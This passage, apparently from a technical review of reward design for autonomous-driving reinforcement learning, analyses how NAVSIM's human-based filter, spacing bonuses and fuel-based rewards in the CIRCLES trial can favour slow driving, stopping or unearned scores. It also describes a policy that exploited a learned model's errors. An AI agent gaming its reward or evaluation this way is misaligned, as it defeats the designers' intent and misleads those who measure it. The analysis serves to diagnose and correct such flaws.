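The successful agent could not have stopped to wait behind the obstacle, because Bogdoll and colleagues fixed its target speed and let it choose only where to drive. Its success under the full penalty therefore doesn't show that an agent free to wait would have chosen to pass. Still, only the penalty differed between this agent's two results, and comparing them suggests that reducing it helped with learning.

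### Using a human driver to identify exceptions

Bogdoll and colleagues read directly from the simulator whether an exception applied. A car on a real road would have to determine this itself, and if it mistook a queue at a traffic light for an obstacle, it would receive only a small penalty for overtaking the queue.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use a recorded human drive instead. Their benchmark, NAVSIM v2, scores driving systems on scenes from real traffic. In its first stage, a system receives camera images from a recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulator drives this path and calculates

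score = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

The first four factors measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions (NC), stays on drivable ground (DAC), keeps out of oncoming lanes (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). A zero in any of them makes the score zero. The weighted average covers time to collision (TTC), progress (EP), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC).

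Before combining these measures, the benchmark applies a filter to each measure m:

filter(m) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and otherwise m(agent).

Cao and colleagues introduced a filter that gives the system full marks on any rule for which the human driver scored zero in the same scene, whatever the system did. The filter is meant to avoid penalising valid behaviour, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past a static obstacle.

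### Passing a stopped van

According to the supplement by Cao and colleagues, the driving-direction score depends on how far the car's centre travels in an oncoming lane within any one second, outside intersections. Less than 2 metres scores 1, from 2 to just under 6 metres scores 0.5, and 6 metres or more scores 0. A car moving steadily in the oncoming lane therefore scores 1 below 7.2 km/h and 0 at 21.6 km/h or more. The lane-keeping score is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds.

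As an example of these rules, suppose a stopped van blocks the car's lane and the oncoming lane is empty. Passing the van takes the car's centre into the oncoming lane and keeps the car off-centre for more than two seconds. The progress measure compares the distance the car travels with the distance a reference planner could safely cover, here assumed to be 33 metres. Passing at 30 km/h scores 1 for progress, passing at 18 km/h scores 0.6, and stopping behind the van after 7 metres scores 0.2. All other measures are 1.

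| What the system does | Human waited | Human passed at 18 km/h | Human passed at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 30 km/h | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Passes at 18 km/h | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Waits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first column also gives the scores without any filter. Waiting scores highest there, much as it does under CIRL's reward. If the human passed at 30 km/h, the filter removes the penalties for driving direction and lane keeping, so passing scores highest.

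The filter works less well in the middle column, where a human who passes the van slowly scores 0.5 for driving direction. Because that score isn't zero, the filter leaves the penalty in place, and waiting still has the highest score. If the human drives at 22 km/h or more, the filter removes the penalty for every system, including one that passes at twice that speed. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents a version for the Autoware driving software, which also requires a human score of practically zero to remove the penalty.

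### What the human's drive leaves open

If the human driver enters the opposing lane for no good reason, for example by cutting a bend, the filter still gives every system full marks for driving direction in that scene, even one that spends all four seconds on the wrong side. It doesn't compare when, where or for how long the human and the system broke the rule. If the human waits behind the van out of caution, a system is still penalised for passing, even if it could do so safely.

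A zero can also come from a faulty record. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a truck hides a traffic light, and the dataset labels the light red although it was green. The filter rightly removes the penalty, but it would also do so if the human had actually run a red light. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers are not always a standard for safety and that the filter could hide important failures.

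Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, found that this filter changed the driving-direction labels in 876 of 103,288 training scenes (0.8 per cent) and the lane-keeping labels in 9,982 (9.7 per cent). The labels are for GTRS-Dense, a system that chooses among 16,384 candidate paths by predicting their scores. In a scene where the human scored zero, its label generator marks all 16,384 paths as obeying the rule.

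Few of the 876 driving-direction scenes look like a simple decision about whether to pass. A car that starts in its own lane behind a van should have many compliant paths that brake or stay in lane. But in 386 of the scenes, every candidate path broke the rule when half marks counted as failures, as they do in training. The median across all 876 was 16,317 failing paths. Most of these cars had probably already entered an oncoming lane when the scene began, or the map wrongly placed them in one. The labels also come from an earlier version of the rule that included intersections, so some scenes may show ordinary turns.

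The altered labels affect what a system learns. Guo and colleagues measured how well GTRS-Dense could tell paths that kept to the lane from paths that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.71 in scenes where the filter had applied to lane keeping and 0.98 in comparable scenes where it had not. When they trained the system for another 300 steps on unfiltered labels, its lane-keeping score in the affected test scenes was 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than after the same training on filtered labels. But its plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, and the total score showed no clear difference.

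In these scenes, the human may have left the lane centre for a good reason, so keeping closer to it is not necessarily better driving. The experiment shows that the filter changes the learned behaviour, but judging which changes are desirable would require inspecting the scenes.

A technical fault can also make the filter give good scores. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that in one documented software configuration of NAVSIM, a numerical error sent simulated paths, including the human's, kilometres off course. The human therefore failed nearly every lane and road rule, and the filter gave every system full marks on the rules the human failed. A test driver that went straight ahead with no information about other vehicles scored 79.6, while the human's own drive scored 74.0.

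When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the scores changed to 13.3 and 88.9. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the numerical method and leaving the filter on also put the blind driver last. The numerical error was therefore the direct cause, and the filter gave credit because of it. Guo and colleagues found no deviations of this size in the human drives their labels were based on, so the same fault does not explain their results.

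NAVSIM's second stage places the system in artificial views near the end of the human's four-second path, where there is no human drive for comparison. *WA-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a driving model tested with NAVSIM, confirms that the filter does not apply in this stage. A system that still has to pass an obstacle therefore receives the full penalty for entering the opposing lane. This penalty carries into the final score, which multiplies the results of both stages.

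On the March 2026 leaderboard, six recent learned systems scored between 98.7 and 100 for driving direction in the first stage and between 86.2 and 97.3 in the second. Their lane-keeping scores fell from about 95 to between 50 and 60. The missing filter may account for part of this, but many second-stage drives also start up to 2 metres to the side of the human's path, which makes lane keeping harder.

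### Obstacles on CARLA's two-way roads

CARLA's newer tests include situations in which a car has to deal with an obstacle beside oncoming traffic. The supplement by Li, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Think2Drive*, describes 39 scenario types, five of which belong to this group:

- A parked vehicle blocks the lane.
- A construction site blocks the lane and takes up more of its width.
- Several crashed cars block a longer stretch, and oncoming traffic leaves a much shorter time to pass.
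- A slow-moving hazard blocks part of the lane. In ScenarioRunner, CARLA's scenario software, this is a group of bicycles.
- A parked vehicle opens its door into the lane.

In the first three cases, the car cannot continue in its own lane. With the bicycles, the car can also slow down and follow them, so an agent that never enters the opposing lane would still make progress.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiply the driving score by 0.60 for each collision with another vehicle, whether it is a head-on crash or a scrape. They also set a four-minute timeout for scenarios that could otherwise block a car indefinitely. Without a timeout, a car stuck halfway along its route would score 50, while one that hit an oncoming vehicle and still finished would score 60.

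An agent that waits at every obstacle and one that passes without checking for oncoming traffic could get the same overall driving score, because the score combines these situations with everything else on the route. To distinguish them, researchers would need to count separately how often an agent passes, waits until the timeout and hits an oncoming vehicle. These counts would be particularly useful for CaRL, where passing still earns more reward than waiting forever.

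### Passing in front of oncoming traffic

With a lower penalty for entering the opposing lane, an agent might learn to pass an obstacle even when another car is coming. Bogdoll and colleagues report no results with oncoming traffic, and their best agent could not have stopped to let a car through. The first CARLA agent's crashes are poor evidence of the effect of its weak penalty, because the agent had barely learned to drive.

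The reward that Bogdoll and colleagues designed does allow a rough calculation of the risk an agent would accept if it could stop. Suppose the agent can pass immediately, with a probability p of a head-on crash, or wait ten seconds and then pass safely. Take ten steps per second and the discount factor of 0.997 used in training, so that waiting reduces the value of everything afterwards to 74 per cent. A crash ends the drive, forfeits the 60 points for finishing and adds the collision penalty c_col. If P is the lane penalty for the whole pass, and discounting during the pass itself is ignored, passing immediately has the higher return when

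60 − P − p(60 + c_col) > 0.74(60 − P),

which means that

p < 0.26(60 − P)/(60 + c_col).

For 20 metres driven outside the lane with c_lane at 1, P is 20 at the full rate and 2 at the reduced rate. The table shows the highest crash risk at which passing immediately would still be worthwhile.

| Collision penalty | Full lane penalty | Reduced lane penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
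| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Reducing the lane penalty raises the crash risk the car will accept by almost half, so the concern is justified. But even with the full penalty, the car will attempt passes that no sensible driver would. It incurs the lane penalty whether it passes now or later, so the penalty gives it little reason to wait for a gap. Raising the collision penalty has far more effect, though a very high one may teach an inexperienced agent not to drive at all. Without discounting, waiting would not reduce the car's total reward, so any additional crash risk would be a reason to wait.

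NAVSIM's score accounts for the danger more directly because it measures collisions and time to collision separately from driving direction. In the van example, if the human passed at 30 km/h on an empty road and the system passes at the same speed but too close to an oncoming car, the system loses the 5 points out of 16 for time to collision. It scores 0.69, slightly less than the 0.75 for waiting. An at-fault collision would reduce its score to zero.

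This protection fails if the human also scored zero for time to collision. Cao and colleagues describe a human who safely passes close to a stationary car in a narrow turn and falls below the time-to-collision limit. If that happened beside the van, the filter would also remove the penalty for a system that came too close to an oncoming car, raising its score from 0.69 to 1. Such cases should be rare, since Guo and colleagues found that the filter applied to time to collision in only 18 scenes.

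Simulated traffic may also hide some of the danger. In NAVSIM v2, other vehicles respond to the system's car, so an oncoming vehicle may brake and prevent a crash that the system risked.

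## Rewards for distance from other vehicles that make slow driving pay

Under CIRL's reward, a car that waits behind an obstacle earns nothing while it waits. A bonus for distance from other vehicles can reward a car for every extra second it spends on the road. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving*, trained a CARLA agent with such a bonus in its reward. By calculation, the agent earns almost twice as much for driving a kilometre of empty road at 30 km/h as at 60 km/h. The paper does not report that the agent learned to drive slowly.

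### An agent that sets its own target speed

About once a second, the agent chooses one of five behaviours: speed up, slow down, change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or carry on. A conventional planner then generates possible paths and passes the one with the lowest cost to a controller, so the agent does not operate the steering wheel or pedals itself. Speeding up or slowing down changes the target speed by a percentage of the current speed. The other three behaviours set the target to the current speed.

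The agent's reward for each decision is the negative of the planner's cost. At the end of a drive, the agent also receives 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision or running out of time, −10 for running a red light and −1 for being in the wrong lane. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing one cost between planner and agent makes learning easier without losing the optimal solution. But that solution is optimal only for the reward as written, so the agent can still learn to drive badly if the cost favours bad driving.

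The paper prints no weights, and it lists distance from obstacles among the costs, which taken literally would reward closeness. Knox and colleagues, who got some of the details from the researchers, give the reward for one decision as

r = −e − 1/(1 + Σv) + Σ(0.02·d_lon + 0.1·d_lat).

The sums run over the planning steps, each a tenth of a second long.

- e is the average difference between the actual and the target speed in metres per second, with later steps counting more.
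- Σv is the sum of the car's speeds, which grows with the distance it covers.
- d_lon and d_lat are the distances in metres to the nearest vehicle, along the road and across it.

If no vehicle is within 20 metres, d_lon counts as 20 and d_lat as 3.5. On an empty road, the agent therefore receives a reward of 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75 per planning step, or 7.5 per second.

### What a slow drive earns

Knox and colleagues calculated the return for driving one kilometre at a steady 60 km/h with no other vehicle nearby, assuming that each decision lasts one second. The car earns 450 for spacing and 100 for reaching the goal, and loses less than 0.5 through the distance term, for a return of 549.6. The other returns below apply the same calculation to slower drives and appear in neither paper. The time limit is the time needed to drive the route at 10 km/h, which is 360 seconds here.

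| Speed | Duration | Spacing reward | Return, no discounting | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 60 s | 450 | 550 | 394 |
| 30 km/h | 120 s | 900 | 999 | 555 |
| 10 km/h | 360 s | 2,700 | 2,787 | 729 |

The slowest drive that still arrives in time has the highest return. The whole difference comes from the spacing bonus, because the car is equally far from other vehicles in every row and a slower drive collects the bonus for longer.

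The other two terms do little to discourage slow driving. The distance term subtracts 0.4 points over the kilometre at 60 km/h and 1.4 at 30 km/h. The speed term penalises only departures from a target speed that the agent itself chooses. If the car changes speed evenly over each decision, it loses about 2 points in total by slowing from 60 to 30 km/h, while the longer drive adds 450.

Without discounting, a larger reward for the goal would not discourage slow driving, since both drives receive it in full. With discounting, a large enough reward could. At γ = 0.99 and one decision per second, an unending bonus of 7.5 per second would be worth 7.5/(1 − 0.99) = 750. Arriving ends that bonus and gives a single reward of 100, so the agent gets a higher return by delaying arrival. Arriving sooner would give a higher return only if the goal were worth more than about 750 points.

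The incentive to drive slowly is weaker in traffic, because other cars tend to collect behind a slow one and the bonus depends on the nearest vehicle in any direction. If a car follows 12 metres behind, measured between the centres of the two vehicles, for a whole kilometre at 30 km/h, the spacing reward falls from 7.5 to 2.4 per second. The undiscounted return falls to about 387, less than the 550 for driving at 60 km/h on a clear road. If the other car would have followed at that distance at either speed, driving slowly still gives the higher return.

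### A parked car

Standing still may score well too. Knox and colleagues give a parked car a return of −3,711, but they assume that its target speed stays at 60 km/h, which deducts 16.67 points per second. In the paper's description, a stationary car that chooses to carry on has a target speed of zero, so its speed term is also zero. Over 360 seconds it gains 2,700 for spacing and loses 360 through the distance term and 50 for running out of time, which leaves 2,290. That is four times the return for a successful drive at 60 km/h. With discounting, the stationary car's return is 631, which is also higher than the returns for the drives at 60 and 30 km/h.

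This figure is less certain than those for slow driving. A percentage increase in speed would never get a stationary car moving, so the software presumably handles starts in a way the paper doesn't describe. If the software gave a stationary car a positive target speed, parking would become much less attractive.

The assumption also affects the test that compares a parked car with one that crashes halfway. Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 175 for the crash at 60 km/h and conclude that this reward wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked. With a target speed of zero, the reward ranks those two correctly but also ranks staying parked above reaching the destination.

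### What the trained agent did

Wang and colleagues tested their agent on CARLA's original four tasks. It completed every drive on empty streets. With traffic, it completed 95 per cent of drives in one town and 88 per cent in another, neither of which it had trained in. These results rule out an agent that stayed parked, but not one that drove slowly, because a drive counted as a success if the car averaged at least 10 km/h. The written results don't include average speeds or journey times for the simulated drives.

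The researchers also tested the agent in a real car on a 700-metre campus road, with its speed capped at 15 km/h for safety. It overtook a cyclist several times, although the cyclist deliberately got in its way. Their simulator examples also include overtaking, so the agent had evidently not learned to always stay behind other road users. How fast it would drive on an open road is unknown, and the road test can't show this because of the speed cap.

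Training may have kept the agent from exploiting the bonus. Its network first learned to imitate human decisions in SUMO, a simpler traffic simulator, and then had 6,000 drives of reinforcement learning in CARLA. Agents that started without this imitation mostly followed the route and didn't change lanes. A policy that starts by imitating humans may never drive very slowly for long enough to learn how much reward this earns.

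Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on the final rewards alone, without the planner's cost. It failed more often than the agent trained on the full reward, both in the training town and in a new one. Frequent feedback evidently helped, but the comparison removed the speed, distance and spacing terms together, so it doesn't separate their effects. If the full reward also made the agent drive more slowly, that could have prevented some collisions and raised its success rate. Journey times for the two agents would show whether it was slower.

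### A penalty that stops on a clear road

A designer can remove the incentive to delay by subtracting 0.75 from the reward at every planning step. The preference for distance stays the same, but time on an empty road now adds no reward. The undiscounted return for the kilometre becomes 99.6 at 60 km/h and 98.6 at 30 km/h. With γ = 0.99, the faster drive has a clearly higher return, 54 compared with 29, because it receives the goal reward sooner.

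The subtraction turns the bonus into a penalty, which reverses the ranking because the agent controls how long the drive lasts.

The penalty can also create an incentive to crash. In a traffic jam with the nearest car 10 metres away in the same lane, the adjusted reward is −5.5 per second. A crash subtracts 50 points and forfeits the 100 for arriving, so its return is 150 points lower than that of an immediate arrival. If more than about 27 seconds of such traffic lie ahead, crashing at once has a higher return than driving on. The original bonus is always positive, so it gives no such reason to end a drive early. A designer who switches to a penalty therefore has to recheck the collision penalty.

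In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) used 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of an American motorway to train a network to predict how the traffic around a car would develop. They then trained a policy inside this learned model to lower the predicted costs over a fixed number of steps. One cost reflected how close the car was to other vehicles, and another reflected how much it overlapped the lane markings.

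If the closeness cost falls to zero when no vehicle is near, as this description suggests, driving slowly on an empty road does not reduce it further. Because the number of steps is fixed, the car also gains nothing by making a drive last longer. But neither cost gives the car a reason to make progress, so neither discourages it from dropping back from the vehicle in front if that lowers the closeness cost.

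A third cost probably discouraged the car from dropping far behind in dense traffic. Henaff and colleagues penalised situations in which their prediction network was uncertain, which keeps the policy close to the driving in the recordings, where dropping far behind would be unusual. The best policy can't have been standing still, because it reached the end of the road section without a collision in 74.8 per cent of tests, against 16.2 per cent for a car that held its speed and direction. But the paper gives no average gap or speed, so a mild tendency to hang back would not show up in its results.

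Without the uncertainty cost, the policy had a lower predicted cost (0.05 against 0.13) but never reached the end of the road. It had exploited errors in the prediction network that gave bad driving a low predicted cost. That failure came from the learned model, so it provides little evidence about the closeness cost, but it shows how much the uncertainty cost contributed.

### Staying behind a slow vehicle

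A penalty for being close to other vehicles can favour staying behind a slow one, even when the reward gives no points for delay. Suppose a lorry drives at 30 km/h along the whole kilometre, and the agent's car starts a little more than 20 metres behind it. The car can stay there or move into the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and pass at 60 km/h. Passing puts the car within 20 metres of the lorry for 4.8 seconds, during which it loses an average of 2 points per second, or about 10 points in total. The figures below apply both versions of the reward from Wang and colleagues and ignore the costs of changing speed.

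| Reward | Follow at 30 km/h | Pass and drive at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, no discounting | 999 | 540 |
| Bonus, γ = 0.99 | 555 | 385 |
| Penalty, no discounting | 99 | 90 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.99 | 29 | 45 |

With the penalty and no discounting, following scores 9 points more than passing, because arriving a minute earlier adds almost nothing to the reward. Discounting favours earlier arrival and reverses the result. A designer who wants the car to pass for good reasons should penalise travel time in the true reward rather than rely on the discount factor.

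A gap of 20 metres is reasonable behind a lorry at 30 km/h. A spacing term that kept growing with distance would be worse, since the car could earn more reward by falling further back. Designers can prevent this by capping the term, as Wang and colleagues did, or by limiting the following distance, as in a motorway trial with 100 cars.

Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, reward the change in the gap instead. Their spacing term is

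|a|·(g′ − g),

where a is 0 if the car keeps its lane and ±1 if it changes lane, and g and g′ are the gaps to the vehicle ahead before and after the step. A car that stays in its lane gets nothing from this term, however slowly it drives, and a car stuck behind a lorry gets a reward for moving to a freer lane.

But the term is not potential-based, because it leaves out the gap the car loses while closing in on the vehicle ahead. Suppose that vehicle is 40 metres away and 5 m/s slower than the car, and the vehicle ahead in the next lane is 100 metres away and moving at the car's speed. Changing lane now gives a reward of 60, before weighting. Six seconds later the gaps are 10 and 100 metres, and the same lane change gives 90. Taken alone, the term gives the car more reward if it drives up close before changing lane. The reward's four other terms may outweigh this.

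Li and colleagues warn in their survey that centring and safety rewards can trap an agent behind slow traffic. They treat such following as a local optimum. In the lorry example, that description fits only the last row of the table, where passing earns more reward than following. Following earns more in the other three rows.

### Two slow cars as a trap

An experiment shows that an agent can get stuck behind slow vehicles even when it gets no reward for spacing. In *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) put a simulated car in the left lane of a motorway, with one slow vehicle ahead of it and another in the lane to its right, both driving at the same constant speed. To pass them, the car first had to slow down and move in behind the second vehicle.

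The researchers compared two agents. One chose steering and acceleration directly. The other was hierarchical, with an upper network that chose a target lane and speed and a lower network that carried out the manoeuvre. After training, each agent drove in 300 tests.

| Result | Direct control | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped the trap | 0% | 97.67% |
| Average speed | 10.29 m/s | 13.42 m/s |
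| Average return | 3.32 | 13.20 |
| Accidents | 0% | 2.33% |

Speed had 94 per cent of the weight in the reward for ordinary driving, while lane centring and smooth steering had 3 per cent each. An accident subtracted 10 points. The published formula gives a centred car about 0.16 per step at 10.3 m/s and 0.97 at the ideal speed of 15 m/s. Leaving the lane centre lowers the reward by at most 0.03 per step. The centring term is very unlikely to have kept the first agent in its lane, so the experiment does not test the survey's warning.

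The hierarchical agent's return was four times as high, so following was not the best policy over a whole test. It may still have been the best policy at the training discount factor of 0.8, which makes an agent look only about five steps ahead. The hierarchical agent took about nine seconds to get past the slow vehicles. At one decision per second, a reward nine seconds away counts for 13 per cent of its value. At two per second, the rate the paper gives for the lower network, it counts for 2 per cent. If getting past earns 0.1 per step until the car is clear, passing has the higher discounted return at one decision per second, but following does at two.

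That would also explain why extra exploration didn't help. Zhang and colleagues raised the initial share of random actions from 50% to 100%, and in other runs made the share fall more slowly, but the direct agent still almost never escaped. In the first stage of training, each of the upper network's decisions lasted until the car had reached the target lane and speed, so five decisions covered much more time than five movements of the wheel and pedals. This probably helped the network discover that slowing down could lead to more reward.

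Escaping was not clearly better driving, however. The hierarchical agent drove 3 m/s faster but had accidents in 7 of its 300 tests, which lasted about 25 seconds each. On a real motorway, nearly everyone would prefer to stay behind the slow cars. The reward favoured escaping because the penalty for an accident was roughly equal to the reward for ten steps of ideal driving.

None of these studies varied the weight of a spacing term alone and measured speed, gaps and collisions, so the case that such a term rewards slow driving is mainly analytical. A direct test would be to train one group of agents on Wang and colleagues' published reward and another on the same reward with 0.75 subtracted at every planning step, then compare their speeds on empty roads. Both versions would favour distance equally, so if the second group drove consistently faster, the published version's reward for delay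 would be the likely cause of the difference.

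## Following-distance limits in a motorway trial with 100 cars

A spacing term can also prevent unwanted driving. In November 2022 CIRCLES, a research project of several American universities, sent 100 partly automated cars into the traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers built for the trial. Their reward penalised fuel use, which a car can minimise by stopping, so the researchers also penalised gaps to the car in front that were too small or too large.

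### Waves in traffic and in the simulator

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly makes the next driver brake a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards. Some cars eventually stop for no visible reason, and drivers burn extra fuel accelerating again. A car that leaves room in front can absorb some of the braking. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports an experiment on a circular road in which one automated car among about 20 others cut fuel consumption by 43 per cent and heavy braking by 98 per cent. The CIRCLES project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10 per cent on a real motorway, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

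The project first tested a learned controller on four cars in August 2021. In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained it. They drove 772 kilometres on the motorway and recorded their speed and the gap to the car ahead. In their single-lane simulator, the first car replays a recorded drive, the agent's car follows it, and between 5 and 25 simulated human drivers follow the agent. The researchers set up the human drivers so that traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s (65 km/h), because otherwise the agent would have no waves to smooth.

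The agent received its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It chose an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s² and could not change lane.

### Why stopping scores well

The reward at each step, a tenth of a second, was

r = 1 − E − 0.002a² − 2P

E is the car's fuel consumption in gallons per hour and a is its acceleration. P is 1 if the gap is below 7 metres, above 120 metres or shorter than one second of driving, and 0 otherwise.

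The aim was to use less fuel per mile. That figure is only available at the end of a drive, so the researchers used fuel per unit of time as a proxy. The two measures agree if every drive covers the same distance. But each training drive lasted 100 seconds however far the car went, so a car could save fuel by not travelling.

Suppose the car burns 1.9 gallons an hour at 30 m/s and 0.3 when idling. Without the gap penalty, it earns −0.9 per step for keeping up with traffic and 0.7 for standing still. With the penalty, a car standing more than 120 metres behind its leader earns −1.3, so keeping up is better. At these consumption rates, standing still would have remained the best policy with a penalty of less than 1.6.

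The limits work because the simulator has one lane and the same leader throughout. Each metre added to the gap is a metre of progress lost, so a maximum gap also sets a minimum for progress. At 30 m/s, traffic covers 3 kilometres in a training drive, and a car that stays between 7 and 120 metres from its leader can fall behind by less than 4 per cent of that distance. At 5 m/s, it can fall behind by 23 per cent of the distance traffic covers, which leaves some room to save fuel by driving more slowly than the leader.

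Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues call the gap penalty essential because a full stop minimises energy use. Jang and colleagues also call stopping the "degenerate energy-optimal solution". Both groups are describing the policy the reward would favour, and neither presents its statement as a report of an agent that learned to stop in training. The calculation supports the claim about the reward, but a trained agent might have settled on something less extreme, such as driving slowly.

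### The rewards for the larger trial

For the 100-car trial, the team developed two kinds of controller. The first again chose an acceleration. Besides the earlier inputs, it received its recent speeds, the gap limits and target speeds for its current position and for points up to a kilometre ahead. A central server calculated these targets from traffic data that were about three minutes old. The reward was

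r = −c₁·Ē − c₂a² − c₃·K − c₄·h/v

where

- Ē is the average fuel consumption of the agent's car and the human-driven cars behind it;
- a is the acceleration;
- K is 1 if the gap is outside its limits, and otherwise 0;
- h/v is the gap divided by the car's speed, or the time gap. This term applies only when the gap exceeds 10 metres and the speed exceeds 1 m/s.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights as 0.06, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.005. A time gap of three seconds therefore lowers the reward by 0.015 per step, while breaking a gap limit lowers it by 0.6.

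Averaging fuel over the whole group rewards the agent for helping the cars behind it. It also makes stopping more attractive, because a stopped car in a single lane holds up everyone behind it, which lowers their consumption too. The time-gap term doesn't discourage this, since it switches off below 1 m/s. The gap limits have to discourage stopping instead, and the researchers enforced them outside the reward as well. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer, the software overrides the agent and accelerates. If the gap becomes too small for the two cars' speeds, it brakes as hard as the controller allows. The minimum gap is 30 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s.

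The controller that the team deployed in the trial worked through the car's own adaptive cruise control. Its reward was

r = −c₁·Ē − c₂|a| − c₃(v − v\*)² − c₄·K

with v\* as the target speed from the server. The new speed term discourages stopping in moving traffic even without the gap limits. But it is another proxy, based on delayed and noisy data. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues warn that following the target speed exactly does not guarantee smoother traffic or reasonable gaps.

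### How much room a wave needs

Suppose traffic is moving at 20 m/s. The leader brakes to 10 m/s over five seconds, holds that speed for five seconds, then takes five more to return to 20 m/s. Over those 15 seconds it travels 100 metres less than it would have at a steady 20 m/s. The target for the car behind is a gap of at least 20 metres, or one second at 20 m/s.

If the car starts 20 metres behind the leader, it has no spare room and must slow down as much as the leader does. A human driver who reacts late has to brake harder, so the wave grows. If the car starts 60 metres behind, it can let the gap shrink by 40 metres. It then needs to slow only to 14 m/s, and can restore the gap later by driving at 19 m/s for 40 seconds. The cars behind it see a much shallower wave. With a gap of 120 metres, the car could keep driving at 20 m/s and remove the wave.

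On a road with several lanes, a 120-metre gap also encourages other drivers to move into it. If a five-metre car moves into the middle, the controlled car has 57.5 metres left in front of it and can absorb only 37.5 of the next 100 metres. To restore the original gap, it has to drive 2 m/s slower than the traffic for about half a minute, which slows the cars behind and makes room for another car to cut in.

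Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues give the same reason for penalising large gaps. They penalised small gaps because these might be unsafe, not because of the waves, although their comparison with the simulated human driver suggests that close following passes waves on. Their controller generally kept larger gaps at low and moderate speeds, which they suggest is part of how it smooths traffic.

The limits, unlike a bonus that keeps growing with distance, let the agent choose its gap from a wide range, so the agent can build up room before a traffic wave and use it when the car ahead brakes.

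### What the limit cost

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues observed that a higher upper limit on the gap saved more energy but usually reduced throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in a given time. They don't publish figures for different limits, but a rough calculation shows how much throughput might fall. If human drivers at 20 m/s each take up 35 metres of road including their own car, a lane carries about 2,060 cars an hour. If 4 per cent of the cars keep a gap of 60 metres instead, throughput falls by about 3 per cent, and with gaps of 120 metres by about 9 per cent. This assumes that nobody fills the gaps and that traffic moves at a constant speed.

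Their simulations also show how lane changes affect the savings. The researchers simulated 200 cars behind six recorded drives, with 4 per cent of the cars using the acceleration controller. The figures are increases in miles per gallon across all the cars.

| Recorded drive | No lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
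| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Lane changes halved the gain on the fifth drive and reduced it on the sixth, which is consistent with other cars using up the room needed to absorb waves. On the first two drives the gain was larger with lane changes, so cut-ins do not always reduce it. Throughput fell by 5 per cent on the sixth drive with lane changes. Human drivers partly made up for the lost capacity by filling the gaps, so cut-ins can help traffic flow even as they make smoothing harder.

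The gap limit had a less obvious side effect in the four-car study. Once the agent learned to stay within 120 metres of the car ahead, it no longer got training at larger gaps. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues found that, at high speeds and gaps above 150 metres, the trained controller slowly decelerated and let the gap grow further. Such gaps can easily occur in real traffic, for example when the car ahead changes lane. The radar also gives a distance of 250 metres whenever it detects no car, including on sharp bends.

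The researchers corrected this after training by blending the agent's choice with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s². The fixed acceleration has a share of

1/(1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10)),

which is 5 per cent at a gap of 90 metres, half at 120 and 95 per cent at 150. The penalty had made large gaps rare in training, but it had not taught the finished controller how to close one.

### The deployed controller in simulation

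Jang and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation before the trial, again with 4 per cent of the cars automated. The deployed controller combined one network for low speeds with another for high speeds. The table compares it with human driving. The ranges cover two versions of the software that sets target speeds, and the percentages are calculated from the published values.

| Traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
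|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17 to −23% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | about 0 | +1 to +2% | about 0 |

Smoothing did not reduce throughput here, although it did in the test of the acceleration controller. The two tests used different controllers and recorded drives, so the effect of the gap limits on traffic flow remains unclear.

The team needed a second network because the low-speed one, used alone in free-flowing traffic, reduced fuel per mile by 25 to 29 per cent but also reduced average speed by 28 to 34 per cent. This is a milder form of saving fuel by stopping, seen in simulation. The cause is uncertain, because the team had not intended the network for these conditions and the target speeds may have been too low. Hand-designed controllers in the same comparison also saved fuel and slowed the traffic, though by less. If the team had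 chosen a controller by fuel economy alone, the low-speed network would have looked excellent in free flow.

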